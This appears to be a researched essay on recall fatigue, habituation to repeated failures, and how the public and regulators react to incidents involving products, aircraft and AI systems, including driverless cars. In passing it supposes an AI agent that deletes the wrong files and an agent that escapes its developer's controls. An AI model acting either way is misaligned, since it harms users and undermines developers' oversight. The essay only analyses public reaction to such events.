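Economists often judge what people want by what they choose, because people can state a preference without having to act on it. By this reasoning, people who keep using a service after a breach have shown that they think its benefits outweigh the risk, whatever they tell a pollster. Agarwal and colleagues interpret their results this way, concluding that customers cared more about convenience than the security of their payments. The high satisfaction in the RAND survey also fits this view, as does the finding that Home Depot stores near a Lowe's did not clearly lose more customers than other Home Depot stores.

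People may keep using a product they object to because they lack a good alternative. Ablon and colleagues found that 37% of people stopped or reduced their business with a company after losing credit card information, compared with 27% after losing health information. Changing doctors or insurers is harder than changing shops. One person who had taken no action after a breach explained, "I cannot change my health insurance." Less concern probably doesn't explain the gap, since people valued their losses more highly when health information was involved.

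People also choose without knowing what they are giving up. When Turow and colleagues asked about the supermarket discount in general terms, 43% accepted. Only 19% accepted if the supermarket would use the data to infer their ethnic background, and 21% if it would infer their health. So a customer who accepts the general offer has not necessarily accepted everything the company might do with the data.

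Harm to other people is a more basic problem for the argument. For every person who logged in to the personality quiz, it collected the data of more than 300 people. Someone could become a victim because a single friend had taken the quiz, and that friend's decision is not evidence of the victim's preferences. Schlackl and colleagues found that people exposed only through a friend also felt betrayed, but were no less willing to keep using Facebook than non-victims were. Leaving would not have recovered their data, and they would have lost the use of Facebook because of someone else's choice.

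Continued use of a product is good evidence of what people want if they can leave easily, know the risks, can find a safer alternative and bear the harm themselves. Home Depot's customers could leave easily if there was a Lowe's nearby, but they probably couldn't find a safer alternative. Most Facebook users could neither leave easily nor find a safer alternative.

### What growing AI use can tell us

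Trout and colleagues found that AI use was growing faster than AI incidents. That doesn't necessarily mean the incidents don't bother people, because some users didn't choose to use AI. An employee may have to use a chatbot because a manager insists, and a customer may have to talk to one because the company no longer answers the phone. Others are affected without using AI at all. Richards and colleagues found that members of the public going about their daily lives made up a larger share of those harmed than users did.

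Pollsters could measure resignation about AI by adapting the two statements about marketers. They would ask whether people want control over how AI affects their lives, and whether they have come to accept that they have little. Ideally, they would ask separately about AI that people choose to use, AI that employers or service providers impose on them, and AI that other people use around them. Someone may feel in control of a chatbot at home but powerless against an algorithm that screens job applications.

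Agreement with both statements wouldn't show how much people care. A company could find out by adding a simple switch that turns off the AI features in its product. If many users who felt powerless turned them off, their earlier use was a poor guide to what they wanted. If hardly anyone did, indifference or consent would be a more likely explanation for their continued use, unless they didn't trust the switch.

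People who choose a chatbot for themselves should find it easier to leave than a social network, because they don't have to persuade their friends to switch too. Developers of such chatbots can lose customers quickly after a failure if those customers believe a competitor is safer. That belief is harder to hold if every developer has frequent failures. Users may then stay because all the options look equally bad, and a safer developer will gain few of them unless it can prove that it is safer.

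## Whether frequent recalls stop people responding

People usually have to do more in response to a product recall than to news of a data breach. Owners have to notice the announcement, check whether it covers their product, and then return the product, get it repaired or stop using it. In 2010 the Washington Post reported that regulators, manufacturers and consumer experts feared "recall fatigue", in which the public ignores recalls because there are so many. *Recall fatigue?* (2010), a post on the food-safety blog barfblog, repeats a remark from Jeff Farrar of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was difficult to spread the word "without oversaturating consumers".

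Recall fatigue means that people act less because there have been so many recalls. A low response rate can't show this on its own, because people may fail to respond for other reasons. Suppose a company recalls a heater, and only 30 of every 100 owners stop using it. Perhaps 40 never heard about the recall, and the other 30 heard but didn't want to give up their heater in winter. Fatigue played a part only if more than 30 owners would have stopped using the heater had recalls been rare.

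### Many owners never get the message

US carmakers must notify owners of a recall by post. *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a study by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that one carmaker found about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be receiving its notices. In a pilot study, canvassers going door to door found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong, mostly because owners had moved or sold the car.

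Heiden Associates' *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a literature review for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), describes a 1981 study of 850 gas water heater owners. In the study, 69% had checked whether a recall covered their heater. More than half of those who hadn't checked said they had received no notice, and only 5% thought the problem was unimportant.

Some people who say they never heard about a recall may have forgotten. NHTSA describes interviews with owners of cars whose Takata air bags could explode and send shrapnel into the cabin. Owners who had received several notices but hadn't gotten the repair often couldn't remember any of the notices.

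People can also know that recalls happen without knowing which ones. For *A Review of Food Recalls in Canada* (2019), Charlebois, Cunningham and colleagues surveyed 1,049 Canadians online in March 2018. About 80% had heard of some food recall in the previous two years. The researchers then named four recalls, one of them invented, and asked respondents which they had heard of. Fewer than 4% recognised the three real recalls and rejected the false one, compared with about 6% expected if everyone had tossed a coin for each answer. A third claimed to have heard of all four.

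### Why people hear about a recall and do nothing

Researchers at Rutgers University interviewed 1,101 Americans by telephone in August and September 2008. According to Medical Xpress' *Study finds many consumers ignore food product recalls* (2009), most said they paid a great deal of attention to food recalls, but only about 60% had ever looked for recalled food at home. Some of the others may never have bought anything resembling a recalled product. But 40% of all respondents thought their food was less likely to be recalled than other people's, which would be a poor reason not to look.

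About 12% said they had eaten food they thought was under recall. The barfblog post gives what is apparently the same figure, but as a share of people who knew they had recalled food at home. If the figure is instead a share of everyone surveyed, the share among people who had such food must be considerably higher, since most respondents had never found any.

Official response rates can make people look more careless than they are. *Product recall effectiveness and consumers' participation in corrective actions* (Raithel, Hock and Mafael, 2023) cites a CPSC figure of 6% for consumer products. But CPSC's *Summary of Recall Effectiveness Meeting #3* (2003) explains that the agency's measure counted people who accepted the company's remedy and missed those who threw the product away or stopped using it.

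Heiden Associates describe a survey about asbestos-lined hair dryers in which far more people stopped using their dryer than accepted the manufacturer's remedy. Of the people who owned a hair dryer, 85% knew about the asbestos problem, and 44% of those had checked their own. About a fifth of those who checked found asbestos, and 85% of this group, or 27 people, stopped using the dryer. Only five of the 27 accepted the remedy, while nine threw the dryer away and 13 kept it without using it.

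If asbestos was equally common in the dryers that nobody checked, owners stopped using about 32% of the dangerous ones (0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85). The manufacturers' records would have shown a response of about 6%. Most of the dangerous dryers stayed in use, but about five times as many people had protected themselves as the records would indicate.

In a 2018 survey that NHTSA cites, 40% of vehicle owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not dealing with a recall, and a later survey by the consultancy Stout found about the same share. Only half of the 2018 respondents were willing to travel ten miles for a repair.

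The European Commission's *Behavioural Study on Strategies to Maximise the Effectiveness of Product Recalls* (2021) also identified effort as a frequent obstacle. It surveyed 10,013 people in ten EU countries and tested their reactions to recall notices. People were much more likely to read and act on a notice sent directly to them than on a general advertisement. The study estimates that injuries from recalled products that people still had cost the EU €378 million in 2019, and that direct contact could have saved €73 million of this.

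Better wording may achieve less. For *Insights into product recall effectiveness* (2020), the UK business ministry, BEIS, showed 3,024 people one of four versions of a fictional recall notice. One was a standard notice, and each of the others added a picture of the danger, clearer instructions or a personal message. The versions made no significant difference to how likely people said they were to respond, although those who saw the clearer instructions expected to respond sooner. In a separate test, people thought a heater was less dangerous if the notice called its recall "voluntary". A company's choice of words can therefore encourage inaction even among customers who have never seen a recall before.

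Raithel and colleagues found that recall participation was 11.4% higher on average when companies offered a full remedy, such as a replacement, instead of a partial one, such as a home repair kit. A higher likelihood of injury did not raise participation overall, but it did when the company had a good reputation. Customers may take a warning more seriously when it comes from a company they trusted, much as investors seem to punish a data breach more when the company had a strong privacy policy.

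### Do people respond less when recalls are frequent?

Charlebois and colleagues concluded that Canadians showed signs of recall fatigue. They based this on Canadians' patchy knowledge of recalls, confidence in regulators and tendency to see food safety as someone else's responsibility. They did not measure whether people ignored recalls, and some of their results count against fatigue. 83% of respondents underestimated the number of food recalls in 2017, so most people hadn't noticed how common recalls were. 57% agreed that recalls had become more of a concern to them over the previous five years, while 17% disagreed.

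A more convincing argument for fatigue comes from William Hallman, who led the Rutgers survey and later did a study for the FDA called *Addressing the Potential for Food Recall Fatigue*. He told Food Dive, a trade news site, that most recalls probably involve products a given shopper doesn't buy, which makes the notices easy to ignore. *Rethinking the Future of Food Recalls* (Hallman and Cuite, 2019) gives the example of allergens missing from the label, which accounted for more than half of recalls of FDA-regulated products in 2018. Shoppers without the allergy have little reason to read these notices, though they matter a great deal to people who have it.

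If Hallman is right, recall notices are rather like false alarms, and the evidence is divided on whether false alarms make people stop listening. The remedy would then be to send people fewer irrelevant notices, which doesn't require fewer recalls. A supermarket that knows what its customers bought could contact only those who need to act.

Hallman and Cuite repeated some of the Rutgers questions in August 2018. About 70% of Americans said they had ever looked for a recalled food, up from 60%, and about 20% thought they had found one, up from 10%. Food recalls had become more common in the meantime, at least through 2013, the last year the USDA Economic Research Service (2018) counted. But these questions can't detect fatigue, because someone who searched the kitchen once in 2009 and has ignored every recall since would still answer yes.

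Asking people about one recall while it is happening would be better. The FDA did this three times in 2023, surveying 1,234 people about frozen strawberries, 1,208 about flour and 1,543 about apple sauce with high lead levels, according to its *Research Program on Foodborne Illness Outbreaks and Food Recall Communications*. If similar surveys also recorded how many other notices each person had recently seen, researchers could check whether those who had seen more were less likely to act.

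Dan Flynn, a food-safety journalist, doubts that recall fatigue exists. In Food Safety News' *Complacency, Not Fatigue, The Only Real Recall Danger*, he points out that Americans sort through plenty of other information without trouble. Richard Raymond, a former head of food safety at the US agriculture department, told him that people who miss the recalls affecting them are probably more complacent than tired. Flynn has no data on behaviour either, so his argument mainly shows that those who believe in recall fatigue haven't proved it exists.

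A test of fatigue would have to vary the number of recalls that people heard about, and none of these surveys or experiments did. Heiden Associates reviewed older statistical studies, which looked at influences such as a product's price, its useful life and whether owners received a direct notice. Raithel and colleagues found only 17 quantitative articles on recall effectiveness of any kind.

The evidence is better on repeated notices about the same recall, which seem to help. In the water-heater study, 57% of owners who heard about the recall through the media checked their heater, compared with 74% of those who also received a letter. NHTSA also concluded that sending several kinds of message repeatedly worked much better than sending a single letter. Some of the improvement probably came from reaching people who had missed the first message. These notices also concerned something the recipients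 owned, so they don't show how people respond after many notices about products they don't own.

A supermarket with a loyalty scheme could run the missing experiment by sending half its customers every recall notice for a year and the other half only notices about products they had bought. It would then compare how the two groups responded to a recall that affected both. If the extra notices reduced the response rate from 60% to 55%, the supermarket would need about 1,500 affected customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

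### Have car owners become less responsive?

Vehicle recalls provide the best long-term records, because manufacturers have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have repaired. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022. The major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the vehicles by the fifth quarter of reporting. The rate ranged from 52% for recalls from 2015 to 69% for those from 2022. NHTSA's 2026 study gives a slightly higher average of 65.8% for 2012–2022. By February 2026, manufacturers had repaired 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025, according to a count by the company Recall Masters that CarPro reported, though many of those recalls were only a few months old.

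The overall repair rate can rise simply because manufacturers recall newer cars, so a peak in the last year doesn't rule out fatigue. Owners of new cars are much more likely to get repairs done than owners of old ones, partly because they still visit the dealer for servicing. The table therefore separates the recalls by the age of the oldest vehicle in each. NHTSA's summary reverses the labels of the last two rows, as its more detailed figures by model year show.

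| Oldest vehicle in the recall | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 89% | 87% | 84% | 80% | 81% |
| 4–9 years | 66% | 66% | 54% | 61% | 66% |
| 10 years or more | 40% | 46% | 27% | 27% | 31% |

Between 2018 and 2022, the rate fell by eight percentage points for the newest vehicles and nine for the oldest, and hardly changed for those in between. So owners became somewhat less responsive, or repairs became harder to get, even though the overall rate peaked.

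Recall fatigue could have caused this drop, but so could the COVID-19 pandemic or parts shortages. About 80% of vehicles got repaired when the manufacturer had a remedy ready within 60 days, compared with roughly 50% when owners had to wait a year. Delays also help explain the low rate in 2015, because the Takata recalls covered many old cars and manufacturers ran short of replacement air bags. Owners who give up after a dealer sends them away may well be tired of recalls, but they can get that way after a single badly run recall.

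NHTSA considered thirteen factors that might predict repair rates, including the manufacturer, the type of fault and the number of vehicles involved, but not the number of recalls an owner had already received. The average rate had earlier risen from 75% in 2004 to about 79% in 2013, according to WardsAuto's *Recall Completion Rates Steadily Improving*, which used a different method. The records show no sign of a long decline, but fatigue could still have a small effect hidden by changes in cars, parts and dealers.

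### Manufacturers can suffer even when owners ignore the notice

A manufacturer can save money at first when fewer owners respond to a recall. Suppose a carmaker recalls a million cars and each repair costs $200. The repairs cost $122 million if owners bring in 61% of the cars and $104 million if they bring in 52%. Recall fatigue would therefore weaken one of the financial reasons to build a reliable car.

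But cars without the repair can still injure people, who can then sue. Raithel and colleagues give the example of IKEA, which reached a $46 million settlement with a couple whose young child died when one of its chests of drawers fell over. IKEA has since started collecting contact details from people who buy certain products, which will make future recalls easier.

Shoppers who don't bother to check the code on a packet of crackers after a recall can still punish the company by choosing another brand next week, which takes almost no effort. In a 2014 Harris poll cited by Food Dive, 55% of American adults said they would temporarily switch brands after a recall, 16% said they would never buy the brand again and 17% said they would avoid everything the manufacturer made. People often overstate what they would do, as they do about leaving a company after a data breach, so companies probably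 lose fewer customers than these figures suggest.

A wave of recalls can still reduce sales, as happened in the toy industry. In 2007 US companies recalled large numbers of toys, mostly because they contained too much lead. Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman reported in 2012 that Christmas sales then fell for the types of toys involved. Sales of infant and preschool toys also fell at manufacturers that had recalled nothing. Parents had evidently not become numb to toy recalls, though evidence from one bad year can't show how they would react after ten such years.

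Likewise, Hallman and Cuite found that after a food recall, some people avoid similar products from other companies, sometimes for years. Like investors judging a whole industry together, this weakens each company's own reason to be careful, but it also gives careful companies a reason to support stricter rules for their competitors.

Frequent recalls may also damage trust in an industry. In IFIC's *Americans' Perceptions Of Food Recalls* (2025), a survey of 1,000 adults, three-quarters thought food recalls were increasing. IFIC also reports that among Americans who lacked confidence in the safety of the food supply, 43% gave "too many recalls" as a reason. These people objected to the number of recalls, whether or not they had ever checked their own food for a recalled product.

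Some evidence suggests that recalls lead manufacturers to make better products. In a 2013 study of the car industry, Kartik Kalaignanam, Tarun Kushwaha and Meike Eilert found that larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and recalls in later years, partly because the cars became more reliable. Some of this may be luck, since a company's worst year is usually followed by a better one. But if recalls caused the rest of the improvement, manufacturers learned from them even though owners left more than a third of the recalled vehicles unrepaired.

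Pressure on companies can make recalls more frequent. Hallman and Cuite say that many food companies now recall products as a precaution because they have realised that a link to illness or death would damage their brands far more than a recall. A rise in recalls may therefore mean that companies are being more careful.

Governments can also get products repaired even when owners ignore recall letters. After the Takata recalls, Australia temporarily refused to register cars that still had the dangerous air bags, so their owners couldn't legally drive them. NHTSA reports that the completion rate reached 99.9%.

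### Warnings and repairs for AI systems

A recalled heater stays dangerous until its owner acts on the recall. A hosted AI model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can repair it without the users' help, just as xAI could switch off Grok's replies. Carmakers can now do something similar by sending software fixes over mobile networks. Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026) dates the first widely recognised recall of this kind to 2014, when Tesla fixed a fire hazard without drivers having to visit a dealer.

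Suppose a hosted AI agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, and the developer only warns its users. If 60% of users read the warning and half of those take precautions, the warning protects 30% of users. If fatigue halves the share of readers who take precautions, it protects only 15%. But if the developer fixes the fault in the model, the fix protects all users, including those who no longer read warnings.

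Fatigue is therefore a bigger threat to safeguards that depend on the user. Chatbots tell people to check important answers, and some agents ask for permission before they act. Most of these requests turn out not to matter, and Hallman expects people to stop paying attention when that is the case. Someone who approves a hundred harmless actions a day may approve a harmful one without reading it. A developer who relies on these requests could blame the user for a failure that was easy to foresee.

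After a developer repairs a hosted model, affected users still need to hear about the fault, because the repair can't restore deleted files or correct a report that someone wrote last month using a wrong answer. The developer may be the only one who knows who those users are.

Easy repairs can also reduce the pressure on developers. A US carmaker has to report a safety defect to NHTSA, write to the owners and file progress reports for years, so journalists and lawyers can follow what happens. A developer may be able to correct a hosted model overnight without telling anyone, unless a law or contract requires disclosure. Users would be safer, but investors, customers and voters would have nothing to react to.

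Downloaded models are more like household goods. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and it often won't know who has the old one. Carmakers have registration records and still fail to reach many owners. Some users will also prefer the old version because a new safeguard, unlike an air bag repair, may block something they want to do. For example, someone who uses a model to make fake sexual images of other people has no reason to install an update that prevents it.

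## When repeated failures increase the pressure

People can easily blame a single failure on bad luck or one careless employee. After a second, similar failure, they may start to blame the product itself and react more strongly than they did to the first, contrary to the habituation argument. Share prices may have reacted more strongly to cyber-attacks after a very large breach in 2015, though the evidence is weak. Two air crashes provide a much clearer example.

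### Two crashes of the same aircraft

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered a flight-control program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add a procedure for this kind of sensor failure to pilots' instructions. In December its analysts estimated that, without a design change, the worldwide fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. Lion Air's co-founder threatened to cancel orders, but airlines kept using the planes. Boeing's shares fell 6.6% on the day of the crash, partly because of fears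 of new tariffs on China, but reached a record high on 1 March 2019.

Nine days later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China and Indonesia grounded the model the next day, and the European Union did so a day after that. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site that suggested a link between the crashes. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

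Boeing's shares fell 11% in two trading days, and the Indonesian airline Garuda asked to cancel its order for 49 of the planes. Boeing's chief executive lost his job in December 2019. A month later, the company estimated the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion. In December 2020 Congress passed a law tightening the way the FAA approves new aircraft.

The second crash drew a stronger response than the first, although it killed fewer people. After the first crash, people could blame Lion Air, which had a poor safety record and had kept flying the plane despite sensor trouble on earlier flights. Ethiopian Airlines had a better reputation. Its pilots had also started to follow the procedure for a nose-down failure and still lost control, which showed that new instructions weren't enough. After the second crash, neither Boeing nor the FAA could claim the danger had been unknown.

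### Why a second failure can be more informative than the first

A second crash can change people's minds more than the first. Suppose a sound new airliner has one fatal crash per five million flights, and a badly designed one has one per 250,000. Before any crash, people think there is a 2% chance that the design is bad. The first crash comes during the first 250,000 flights, and the second during the next 250,000.

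The chance of exactly one crash in 250,000 flights is 36.8% for the bad design and 4.8% for the sound one, so each crash multiplies the odds that the design is bad by about 7.7. After the first crash, people think there is a 14% chance that the design is bad, and many might reasonably keep flying. After the second, they think the chance is 55%. A third crash would raise it to 90% and a fourth to almost 99%.

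In the earlier model of share prices, each incident moved investors less than the one before because they were refining an estimate of how often incidents happen. In this model, people choose between two explanations, and new evidence moves them most when they are undecided. Their reaction therefore grows at first and shrinks once nearly everyone is convinced. If AI failures follow this pattern, a weak response to the first few similar incidents would not reliably predict the response to the next one.

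The calculation assumes that people recognise the failures as similar. Investigators could compare the two flights because aircraft carry recorders and regulators publish their findings. When an AI agent does something harmful, outsiders often don't know which model it used, so they may treat two failures with the same cause as unrelated accidents.

Boeing's later history suggests that regulators stayed alert. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and soon stopped Boeing from increasing production. However, politicians had criticised the FAA for acting too slowly in 2019, so it had its own reputation to protect. Boeing is also only one case, and people remember it because the response was so strong.

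### Which failures alarm people?

In his 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that the public reacts to what an accident suggests about the future as well as to the harm it has done. An accident has high signal value if it suggests that a danger is new, or worse than people had thought. This is most likely when people dread the danger and think that nobody understands it well.

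Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, compare a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. The train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider concern, because people know roughly how trains fail. The reactor accident may alarm a whole country even if it hurts nobody, because people fear that the operators don't understand the system or can't control it. Evidence that managers have concealed a risk can have the same effect.

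Chatbots that invent facts are becoming as familiar as train wrecks, and people learn little about AI's risks from one more case. An agent that escapes its developer's controls has much higher signal value, meaning that people learn more about those risks from it, even if it does no damage. Repetition can lower signal value by making a failure familiar, or raise it by showing that the developer's last fix didn't work.

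Kasperson and colleagues built a broader framework around this idea. Information about an accident passes through scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends, each of whom can make it seem more or less serious. Concern tends to grow when coverage is heavy, experts disagree in public, or the story is dramatic or brings frightening images to mind. Heavy coverage also reminds people of earlier failures, so a series of incidents can make each new one seem worse.

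People act on what they hear about an accident, and their actions have further effects. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, but Kasperson and colleagues say it devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation, more public opposition and less use of reactors worldwide. Some of the response may even have added to the danger, because plants shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, and these are the riskiest phases of operation.

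The same process can reduce public concern about serious dangers. Kasperson and colleagues' examples include smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, which attracted little public attention relative to the harm they did. These harms were frequent, undramatic and spread across millions of people, as many AI harms are.

The framework is better at explaining a strong reaction afterwards than at predicting one. Kasperson and colleagues themselves say it is not yet a full theory. A report published by the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2001), found it useful for raising research questions but too simple in its treatment of the media. The report also found that people draw on their own experience and knowledge rather than passively absorbing what experts tell them.

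In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied when earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents make governments pay attention. He calls an event a potential "focusing event" if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, and mainly affects one place or community. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at about the same time. The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes could not have been a focusing event in December 2018, because the public learned of it only a year later.

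Most AI incidents don't meet these conditions. Ordinary incidents are no longer rare, and their victims often have nothing in common. A severe incident could still meet the conditions, and campaigners might cite the many small ones before it as examples.

Even a widely noticed disaster may not produce a law. Birkland found that outrage over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over rules for cleaning up spills. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and politicians were already deeply divided over nuclear power. This is compatible with the heavy costs that Kasperson and colleagues describe, since public opposition can hurt an industry even if Congress passes nothing.

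### Do disasters change policy?

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested across 85 countries whether disasters usually lead to reform, as famous examples like Exxon Valdez can suggest. Under a United Nations agreement, governments rated their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, using a scale from one to five. The study compared each country's ratings for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015 to see whether they had improved more in countries that suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters in the earlier period.

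About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but the link with disasters was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, whether the researchers counted disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their long-term averages. Chile's rating rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase, while Japan's did not change, despite the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

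The study may have missed some reforms. A government that acted quickly after a flood in 2008 would already have raised its rating for 2007–2011, which would make its later improvement look smaller. Governments also rate themselves, and officials may judge their policies more harshly after a disaster has exposed the gaps. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked whether countries that started with high ratings had less room to improve, and found that this did not explain the result.

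Natural disasters also differ from AI incidents because no company causes an earthquake. Mass shootings are closer in one respect, since people can propose restrictions on a product and the industry can resist them. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) examined US state gun laws from 1989 to 2014 and found that a mass shooting led to a 15% increase in the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the next year. The increase was larger when the shooting got more media coverage.

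The bills often did not lead to the laws that gun-control campaigners wanted. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The researchers found no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures. A shocking event can make politicians act, but what they do depends on their existing beliefs. After an AI disaster, some politicians might call for limits on AI companies, while others might call for more AI to defend against the next attack.

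Repetition may help campaigners prepare. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review, a business-school magazine, that supporters of gun control had become better organised, so they would be well informed and ready with specific policies when each new event occurred. Their opponents organised too, and the magazine cites a count of more than 400 cities and towns that had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

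### When one algorithm fails, people doubt the others

Repeated failures can also add up across companies if people treat all AI systems as one kind of thing. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In the first experiment, people read a news article about mistakes in calculating disability benefits in Arkansas. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistakes, and half that a person had. Those who read about the algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from one (unlikely) to seven (likely). Those who read about the person rated a person in Kentucky on the same scale.

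The table gives the average ratings from four of the experiments. The effect size is the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Mistake and participants | Another algorithm | Another person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, online volunteers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
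| Fraud checks, people in computing and high-tech fields | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, online volunteers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

People with a technical background generalised about as much as everyone else. In the unemployment experiment, people who scored higher on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms were no less likely to generalise. Generalising seemed to depend instead on whether people thought algorithms were all much alike. They rated algorithms as considerably more similar to one another than human officials were.

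In another experiment, telling some participants that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, lowered the rating for another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating for another person. Human oversight also removed the gap between the two ratings. People expected fewer mistakes when an algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision.

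Distrust of algorithms also made people less willing to use public services. In three experiments, people who read about an algorithm's mistakes were 0.5 to 1.0 points less inclined to apply for help than those who read about a person's mistakes. The participants only imagined needing help, so they might behave differently if they actually needed it.

Every group in the main experiments read about a mistake, so some of the gap may reflect an existing belief that algorithms are unreliable. But that belief would have given people little reason to change their ratings after the warning about different contractors. Each experiment also used only one failure, so the results can't show whether the effects of a tenth failure would spread as far as those of the first.

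Laboratory experiments described in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people conclude too much when AI fails at a task humans find easy. They assume the system can't do harder tasks either, as would often be true of a person. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may therefore increase public distrust of AI more than one that makes a subtle mistake in a medical report.

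Generalising from one AI system's failure to others is sometimes reasonable. Many chatbots from different companies run on the same few underlying models, so a fault in one can be evidence of a fault in the others. Longoni and colleagues think that the government systems in their experiments, by contrast, were unlikely to resemble one another.

### Why this can weaken a company's own incentive

Suppose five robotaxi companies each have 100,000 regular riders, and a serious crash at one of them leads 20,000 riders to leave the company they use. If riders judge each company separately, all 20,000 leave the company that crashed and switch to the other four. If riders think all robotaxis are alike, 4,000 leave each company and go back to driving.

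| | Riders judge companies separately | Riders think all robotaxis are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Company that crashed | −20,000 | −4,000 |
| Each of the other four | +5,000 | −4,000 |
| Whole industry | 0 | −20,000 |

In the second case, the industry as a whole faces far more pressure, but the company responsible loses only a fifth as many riders. This weakens each company's own reason to be careful, as happens when investors judge a whole industry together. A careful company can even lose most of its riders because of crashes it could not have prevented.

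In the 1980s, according to Kasperson and colleagues, Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, fell by more than 25%.

Companies that suffer for each other's failures have a reason to supervise each other. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute had relatively few members to watch, and a regulator supported its work. AI developers could do something similar, but an agreement among the largest ones would not cover people who modify and share free models.

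How far blame spreads depends on what people think went wrong. Investigators traced both 737 MAX crashes to Boeing's design, so passengers had little reason to avoid Airbus. In another of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, people who read about an algorithm's mistake were more likely to expect one from a different algorithm (5.14) than people who read about a brand's mistake were to expect one from a different brand (4.21). So a failure that newspapers blame on "AI" may hurt the whole industry, but more of the damage may stay with one company if they blame that company's decisions.

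### Driverless cars since 2018

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any AI product that can kill people. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and she became the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Eight days later Arizona's governor, who had earlier welcomed Uber to the state, suspended its permission to test there. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia also paused their tests on public roads. Uber resumed testing on a small scale that December and sold its self-driving division two years later.

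Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its permits after a series of incidents. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

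California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. California's regulators had become stricter with each incident. But the apparent concealment may have mattered as much as the repetition, because it suggested that the regulators couldn't rely on what Cruise told them.

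The regulators did not punish the whole industry. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept its permits and expanded from about 250,000 paid rides a week in spring 2025 to more than half a million by November 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

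On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

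Eight years after the Uber crash, regulators still acted within days or weeks, even when a failure had hurt nobody. But they restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, and Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. This penalty was milder than those Uber and Cruise faced, perhaps because regulators have become more tolerant, or perhaps just because the incident was less serious and Waymo had a better record.

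The American Automobile Association (AAA) has regularly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car:

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after the Uber crash | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| January 2024, after the Cruise incident | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

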